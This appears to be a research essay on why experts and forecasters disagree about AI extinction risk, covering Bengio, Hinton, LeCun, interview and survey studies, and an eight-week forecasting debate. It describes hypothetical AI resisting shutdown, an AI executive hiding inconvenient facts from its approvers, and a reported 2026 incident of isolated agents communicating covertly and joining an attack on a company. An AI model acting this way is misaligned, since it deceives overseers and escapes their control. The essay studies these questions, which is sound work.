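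In another answer, he considers an AI that has a goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach the goal without breaking any reading of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, and is likely to find readings that follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. Company lawyers already do this with tax and safety law. He relies partly on instrumental goals to explain why an AI might resist being switched off, but his simplest suggestion is that a few people might deliberately give it a goal of self-preservation.

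He answers the comparison to Pascal's wager by pointing to a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction-level harm, which is far too high to dismiss as a tiny chance multiplied by a huge loss. He admits that such estimates are subjective and should not settle policy on their own.

The essay makes a stronger case that governments should take precautions than it does for how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio repeatedly asks people who aren't worried for strong evidence that advanced AI will be safe. That is reasonable given the stakes, but a critic who can't supply this evidence may still be right that the danger is small.

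By this time he was writing about "x-risk", reward tampering and loss of control, none of which he had mentioned to Knight. He had encountered some of these ideas in 2017, but he discussed them fluently in public only after he became worried.

### After the change

In late 2023 Bengio began chairing what became the International AI Safety Report. For the report, more than 70 experts, with a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, summarised the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Bengio is therefore an insider now, but he formed most of these ties after his views had changed.

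In February, The Singju Post (2026) introduced an interview with Bengio by describing his move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic focus on AI that is "safe by design". He may be right to be more hopeful, though he now runs an organisation that depends on this approach working.

Hinton did not take a safety job. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and has kept warning about AI in his own metaphors. In August 2025 he suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI systems, returning to the one exception he had allowed ten years earlier. That autumn he and Bengio both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton fits the definition of an informed outsider fairly well and is a clearer case than Bengio.

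The two men's cases are not independent, however. They have known each other for decades, and Bengio credits the argument about digital hardware to a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. But Bengio had signed the pause letter before that talk, so Hinton's alarm did not cause his initial concern.

### The third prizewinner

LeCun saw the same systems but stayed calm. When Hinton left Google, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted a "new renaissance for humanity", according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. He completely rejected the idea that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter.

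Yann LeCun had also engaged with the arguments. He signed the 2015 letter, and Krueger's comment listed him among those who had moved by about 2016. In 2019 he argued with Russell about instrumental convergence in a long public Facebook thread that Bengio also joined. So engagement with the community doesn't easily explain why Bengio became alarmed and LeCun did not.

In an interview with The Hub, LeCun said that nobody had yet invented the architecture for human-level AI, and that asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Bengio used to believe almost the same thing. In his 2023 post, he recalls thinking that human-level AI would probably be quite different from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. ChatGPT persuaded Bengio, but not LeCun, that current methods might be most of the way there. GZERO Media's *AI's existential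 risks* reports Bengio's view that people exaggerate the split, and that he and LeCun differ on the timeframe. The timeframe explains part of their disagreement, but LeCun would still object to the idea of domination even if human-level AI arrived next year.

LeCun could also have absorbed his view from his employer, Meta, which had an obvious interest in people staying calm about AI. But he kept his doubts about language models after leaving in late 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. That company also gives him a reason to think language models are a dead end.

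Hinton and Bengio show that people can become alarmed without first taking a job in the community, but their cases don't show how often the evidence that moved them alarms other researchers. Newspapers around the world report it when a famous scientist leaves Google and says that his life's work may kill everyone, but not when a professor tries GPT-4 and keeps her earlier views. If ten eminent researchers became alarmed in 2023, the public would have read the same ten stories whether there were 20 eminent researchers in total or 500. To learn how often the evidence has that effect, someone has to ask the researchers who never made the news.

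## AI researchers who were shown the arguments

Most AI researchers have never signed an open letter about extinction or been asked about it by a newspaper. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 of them in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In each one, Gates presented some reasons to worry about advanced AI and then discussed the researcher's response.

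According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the 97 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so people who disliked that subject had no obvious reason to refuse. Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was still usually below 5%, and thought the people who replied were more likely to be friendly and sociable, and to have time to talk or want the payment.

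The researchers had a median age of about 30, and 38 of them were doctoral students. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

### What they heard and how they answered

The conversation first covered whether AI would ever be able to do every current human job, and when. It then turned to the alignment argument, which is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. In the example, someone tells an AI acting as chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to express all of that mathematically.

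The last argument was instrumental convergence, though it wasn't called that. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave out the inconvenient facts.

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the alignment argument valid, and 55 called the shutdown argument valid. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the same argument invalid, as at least 18 did with the alignment argument.

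Of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. A little over half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who knew it. So the opening argument for AI risk can appeal to many researchers who were not selected through a forum or reading group.

People who accept one step of an argument seem more likely to accept the next, so a long argument loses fewer people than Trammell's ten-step example suggests. That example assumes that people accept or reject each step independently. About 58% of those who gave an opinion accepted the alignment argument, and about 60% accepted the shutdown argument. If the two answers had been independent, about 35% would have accepted both, but 44% of the academics, who made up most of the sample, did so.

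People who rejected the alignment argument often said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that developers would test a system before releasing it, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would give a system an objective that caused this behaviour, and that people or other AIs would be watching. Seventeen researchers thought misuse was the bigger problem.

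In most of these objections, the researcher accepts that something could go wrong but is confident that developers will deal with it. Insiders have standard answers to all of these objections, but an hour leaves little time for those answers or the researcher's replies.

Some researchers changed their position while they talked. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of those nine transcripts, and in each the denial came before the estimate. These researchers may have been persuaded, or they may just have been thinking about the question for the first time.

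### Five months later

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got replies from 82. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not email the other 11, who had agreed beforehand that Gates could share their interview transcripts. They appear to be the 11 people in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, five of whom came from recommendations, so the follow-up probably covers only people from the conference sample.

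The 51% who reported a lasting effect were not necessarily persuaded, because the question did not ask what the effect was or whether it made them more or less worried. About 45% of the people who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Seven of the 19 people who had said during the interview that they had not changed their minds also reported one. Gates admits that it is hard to know what people meant by a lasting effect or a new action, though the comments some of them added suggested something meaningful.

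In the interviews themselves, Gates asked some researchers more directly whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added the question only in later interviews, and tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If none of the other interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

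Interest in working on alignment also did not predict action. Thirteen people said they might be interested, usually if they could learn more or find a suitable problem, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did report doing something new had either turned down the idea of alignment research or given no answer.

An hour on Zoom doesn't give anyone new friends, readers or funding, so absorption can't easily explain an effect that lasts five months. But there was no comparison group, and the person who had presented the arguments also asked the follow-up question. AI also kept improving between the interviews and the email. DALL-E 2, which helped change Aaronson's mind, came out during that time.

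### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a written survey based partly on these conversations. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, grouped them with the help of Yampolskiy's list, and turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied.

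AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research. The average ratings for five of the statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
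| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups almost agree about self-preservation, although philosophers dispute that step more than most. They disagree much more about whether current methods can produce AGI and whether people could switch off a badly behaved system. This fits the case of Bengio, who already knew the arguments in 2023 but changed his mind about how close the technology was. It also fits Gates's finding that hardly anyone worries about AI risk without first believing that AGI will arrive.

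Academics and industry staff were only mildly sceptical, since their scores were close to the neutral score of 3. Across the sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

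Field puts the safety group at 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people, but probably only seven answered, because all nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). Most of the safety researchers came from a single programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's survey.

### Do people worry because they know the terms?

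Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who said they knew it "well" or "a fair amount". About 16% more knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The paper does not split the 63%, so the share who had heard of the term is at least 37% and probably higher.

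Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs. At least 14% of the sample must have agreed with this, a view close to the community's, while knowing next to nothing about the term "instrumental convergence".

The least worried respondents tended to know the fewest safety terms. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching sceptics the concepts should make many of them more worried.

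The correlation doesn't show that learning the terms makes people worried, because worry can also lead people to learn the terms. Someone already concerned about AI applies for a safety fellowship and learns there what instrumental convergence means, while her unconcerned colleague has no reason to look it up. This self-selection would produce the same correlation even if learning the term had never changed anyone's mind.

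The seven safety researchers on the fellowship could account for much of the result by themselves. If they average 3.5 on the survey's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and familiarity is unrelated to worry among the other respondents, then by a rough calculation the gap between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. The 3.5 is a guess, but a plausible one for people on a safety fellowship. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

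The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning. A sceptic could therefore make the opposite argument, that they worry because they don't know enough about how the systems work, but the evidence for it is no better.

### A five-minute reading test

Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. Respondents rated the statements, spent up to five minutes reading their passage, and then rated the statements again.

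The first passage, by Stuart Russell, summarised the alignment problem. The second came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

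After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the passages clearly moved people more than the Wired article did. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some readers were scathing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from the number of transistors on a chip.

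Field takes the result as a sign that people have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. Alternatively, five minutes may have been too short, or the sample too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reading one good page would change sceptical researchers' minds.

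The results differ from those of the interviews partly because they were measured differently. Half of the interviewees said that a conversation had affected their beliefs, while Field compared people's ratings before and after. A researcher might truthfully say that an argument had influenced her thinking and still give the same rating. But a conversation also lasts longer and lets people raise their own objections. The forecasters who later debated the subject for eight weeks had much more time and opportunity to do so.

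### Studying the case without reaching a view

A data scientist who helped run Finland's effective altruism group spent much more than five minutes on the arguments. She had a master's degree with a focus on machine learning and about five years' experience in the field. In 2019 a fellow member recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She borrowed it from the library but soon gave up and returned it.

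According to the drop-out argument, she should have dropped out at that point. But she liked the group and stayed, so the subject kept coming up, and she found reasons not to deal with it. She said that misuse of AI was more urgent, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk anyway. For a while she thought that "AI" at work and "AI" in effective altruism were different things. Meanwhile, her apparent lack of worry had made one friend less worried about AI, because she knew about the technology.

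In 2021 she read *Superintelligence* to the end and took AI risk less seriously afterward. Passages such as a proposal to borrow the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse put her off. She much preferred Russell's *Human Compatible*, which persuaded her that people could approach the subject sensibly, though it still seemed far from anything practical. She then took an online course on AI safety, where she found three people who had worked in machine learning before they became convinced, all of whom said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

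She also asked friends what they had read before they were convinced. Most often, they said they had started reading because they had always thought the subject was important, which is an example of filtering.

During the course, she noticed that she had stopped speaking as herself and had developed a mode she called "me but AI safety compatible". In this mode she used the right slang, referred to things she had read and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Her beliefs had changed much less than her vocabulary, which alone would have suggested to an observer that the community was absorbing her. She thought the mode was part of the reason, because new arguments changed the opinions she expressed in it but not her own intuitions.

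She came to think that the usual reasons for expecting AI safety to be easy were bad, and she could explain why her old university was wrong to teach that a superintelligent system would understand what people really meant by "make me paper clips". But she remained fairly sure that deep learning alone would not produce AGI, and she could not say how important AI risk was.

She had reason to fear either answer, because if the risk was serious, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. She finally asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she decided to treat AI risk as unimportant. They said yes, so at least some of the social pressure had come from her own expectations.

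### Sceptics within effective altruism

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 sceptical effective altruists, recruited from the movement's online groups. The interviewer accepted only people who thought that general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction (leaving aside deliberate misuse), or that effective altruists overrated AI safety as a cause.

Some of the sceptics' doubts came from ignorance. The interviewer found that some people relied on arguments others had already refuted, but had never seen the refutations and had stopped thinking about the matter. Still, only 10% had spent less than ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. Half had spent between 10 and 50 hours, and 40% had spent 100 hours or more. The interviewer, who believed the risk was substantial, had spent about 150. A quarter of the sceptics worked professionally with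 AI or machine learning.

The researchers raised different objections. Some thought alignment would be easy, and others thought it was impossible. One argued that learning statistical patterns is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, so the success of models such as GPT-3 did not show that the missing part was any closer. Another, who worked in medicine, said a computer would never produce its own reasonable prediction on a complex question, such as when AGI will arrive. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely, so anyone who relied on that objection has had a reason to reconsider.

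Several of the researchers seemed to think that people held the community's beliefs because they belonged to it. One traced many of the arguments to a few respected thinkers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and said that people outside effective altruism did not seem to reach the same beliefs on their own. Another thought that working on AI risk brought status, and that nobody who had put so much effort into the problem would want to admit it was less serious. A third distrusted a charitable movement in which AI researchers called for more money for AI research.

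The interviews show that some people can spend 100 hours studying AI risk, among friends who take it seriously, without being persuaded. They can't show how many people remain sceptical after that much study, because the interviewer recruited only sceptics. After 22 conversations with critics, only a few of their arguments seemed convincing to the interviewer, whose position had not meaningfully changed.

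## Sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk to spend eight weeks debating it with 11 people who were worried about it. The payment gave the sceptics a reason to stay for the whole case. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The institute recorded everyone's probability estimates at the start and the end. By comparison, Field's reading test gave people five minutes with the arguments, and the interviews with sceptical effective altruists did not measure what anyone had believed beforehand.

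Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to locate or settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, that version added two authors, Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to only its "limits".

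### The tournament that came first

The institute had already run a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, to forecast threats to humanity and gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI.

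Rosenberg and colleagues quote several people who doubted that the tournament had been much of a debate. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that his team's engagement seemed to fall off over time, with fewer comments and messages. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was not prepared to argue with them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. He thought even a smart person couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions.

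### Eleven on each side

The 2023 study was partly a response to these complaints. The institute chose the sceptics from the tournament, picking people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and been easy to work with. Two were domain experts and the rest were superforecasters. For the other side, it wanted people likely to give a figure above 10%. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, whom to invite, and ended up with AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

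The sceptics started with homework. It included *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Karnofsky.

Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The institute paid participants for up to ten hours a week, and some carried on unpaid. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

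The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Many people who worry about AI would find this definition too narrow, because it would not count an AI that took permanent control but left most people alive.

### How far they moved

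| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast, but only to correct a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

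The six insiders who lowered their forecasts mostly gave reasons that don't seem to come from the sceptics' arguments. Three said they had become more hopeful about policy, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were beginning to react. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public attitudes made a slowdown seem more likely. A fourth had come to understand better how often other species died out after humans appeared, which may have come from the debate. A fifth moved some probability from extinction to AI "takeover", which lowered the forecast without implying a better future. The sixth gave no reason.

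The narrow definition explains some but not most of the gap between the groups. When the institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

The sceptics heard the whole case and stayed sceptical, as filtering would predict. But they had already taken part in the tournament, and the institute chose them because their risk estimates there were low. Trammell's claim was about people picked at random, who are probably easier to persuade than people who have already rejected the case in writing.

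### Whether they understood each other

The sceptics seem to have taken in the arguments they heard. At the end of the study, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists were similar. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why alignment is difficult, what instrumental convergence is, and why competing companies might be careless. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, wrote the other side's case in character, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

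A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's first argument, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This is a serious omission because the sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to happen. If survival depends on many events, each additional one makes extinction more likely. Someone could learn all the other arguments and still not see why the concerned group started from such a high estimate.

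The researchers compared the lists themselves and did not ask either side whether the other had understood it. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Some people complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics therefore come close to being informed outsiders, but no insider approved their summaries.

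### What would change their minds

Participants and staff spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. They came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the overall risk if it happened.

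A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, she has to lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%. The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%.

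The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether tests for dangerous capabilities will lead METR or a similar group to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The median sceptic thought this had a 1% chance of happening and would raise their estimate on the main question from 0.1% to 1% if it did. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate on the main question from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate slightly if the tests find nothing.

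Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, were a typical pair. On the researchers' measure, learning the answer to even this crux would be expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement. If the answer was yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so both would be more worried but further apart in percentage points.

The question's wording may also matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong thought that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. A model could do some alarming things and still not meet that criterion.

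The sceptics wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to progress in theory. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that someone had solved it in principle, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median among sceptics would not change. Four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models would not change the median estimate in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples were easy to produce, and one sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to have found some.

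For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all.

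People might follow their peers out of deference, or because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the evidence is the likelier reason. If it is mostly deference, superforecasters could all be waiting for the typical superforecaster to change their mind first. Social influence would then be keeping the sceptics sceptical in much the same way that it is supposed to turn critics of AI risk into believers.

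### Trusting long arguments

The two groups also disagreed about what kind of argument deserves trust. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was more willing to follow an argument through several steps to an unfamiliar conclusion. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

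Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about what this difference meant. One wrote that it was a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasoned this way about other subjects too. Otherwise, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, probably in several steps.

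In a further reply, a writer accepted this explanation but denied that it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The writer said an argument that can't persuade smart people chosen for their good predictions is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The writer also thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history.

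The sceptics' forecasting record is a good reason to take them seriously, but only if it carries over to a very different kind of question. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days, and nobody has a record of forecasting the year 2100. A person who distrusts long-range predictions should also be wary of 0.12%, because it is a confident claim about 77 years of a new technology. Some of the sceptics were modest about this. One, called Gus, said that long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable.

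### 2045 and 2450

The groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

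The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting powerful AI to take centuries to displace people. Some important tasks might still need humans, as driving does despite years of work on self-driving cars. Machines might be slow to learn physical skills, which they would need to gain power over the physical world. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI would speed up its own development.

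They also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth, and most sceptics saw no reason why an AI's goals would require killing everyone. But people have driven many species extinct without wanting to, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. The concerned group similarly argued that an AI might kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

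The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) said that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale.

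The two groups do agree, but less closely than it sounds. The list of disasters includes deliberate misuse by people, which many critics of AI risk have always worried about. The groups also differ widely on timing. The concerned group put 35% on one of these disasters happening before 2100, and the sceptics put 7.6%. The two groups would therefore give a government very different advice about what to do this decade.

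The participants might not agree on what would count as good news. The institute asked about "transformative" growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would be proof that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others thought it would be proof that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

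### Since the debate

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions that already had answers and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

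This weakens the argument from the superforecasters' record, because they did worse than the experts on the subject in dispute, but it does not show that they are wrong about extinction. In the 2023 debate, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. If that happened, they would have raised their forecast on the main question only from 0.10% to 0.12%. A sceptic could have expected the OpenAI model's geometry result without becoming more worried.

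In a survey the institute published in June 2026, the median superforecaster expected general AI in 2047, and the median expert on its panel expected it in 2050. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which the AI must beat 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters therefore no longer expected general AI later than that panel did. But the sceptics of 2023 had already expected powerful AI this century while putting the risk at about one in a thousand, so an earlier date does not necessarily mean that superforecasters now see more danger.

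Events in 2026 have some bearing on the capability crux but do not settle it. In August METR reported on an incident during a July security test at OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. This should surprise anyone who thought AI would stay safely under human control until 2030. But the attack alone does not show that models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown in the wild, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out. In 2023 a sceptic called James warned that a model might pass the capability test "only barely", and that people would then step up their safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, roughly the response he expected.

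### What eight weeks online could not test

With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants could make a large difference. The institute also chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the study cannot show how an undecided person would respond. Open Philanthropy's role is less of a problem than it might seem. It took AI risk seriously and helped pick the people who argued for that view, which if anything should have strengthened their case, but the sceptics still didn't accept it.

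The study is a much better test of the arguments than of absorption into the AI safety community. The sceptics met the other side on a forum and on video calls, often with a moderator present, and returned to their usual lives in June. They did not need a job, an audience or friends in the community, and would have lost nothing by disagreeing with it. Karnofsky had much closer contact with the community.

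The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that future participants could spend more time on the project and meet in person. This might well produce more agreement, but it would be hard to tell whether the extra hours of argument or the friendships caused it. A third group, who met socially but did not discuss AI, would help to separate the two effects.

### Adversarial collaborations in other fields

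Scientists who try this method on other subjects do not often convert each other either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group. One scholar said that people just open their minds a little wider. No one said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

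All of these scholars had finished their projects or nearly finished them, so the survey leaves out the collaborations that fell apart. It also relies on what people say about their own beliefs. By that standard the AI debate might look like a success, because 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for some reason other than a typo. But the sceptics' changes were tiny in absolute terms, and at least three of the insiders were responding to events outside the debate. (Philip Tetlock, who is known for his research on superforecasters, is an author of both studies.)

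The scholars also had an advantage, because they could run an experiment and look at the result together, while the forecasters could only agree on what to look for and wait until 2030.

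## Alignment researchers who became more optimistic

Some people work on AI safety for years and end up less worried than many of their colleagues, so immersion in the community does not always raise concern. Some never found the usual case for AI risk convincing, and others believed it and later changed their minds.

### Safety researchers who doubted the usual case

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about people developing advanced AI safely. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave worked on AI safety, while Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson did not. Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarised all but the Davis conversation in his Alignment Newsletter. He found that all four were fairly unconvinced by the traditional arguments and doubted that AI would improve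 in sudden jumps. They also thought safety would be easier to work on once researchers had powerful systems to study, and expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to try to fix the problems as evidence of them grew.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave an "extremely rough" estimate, before accounting for other researchers' opinions, of about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if those then concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. He thought this despite giving general AI about a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was hopeful mainly because he expected systems to fail in small ways first and people to learn from the failures.

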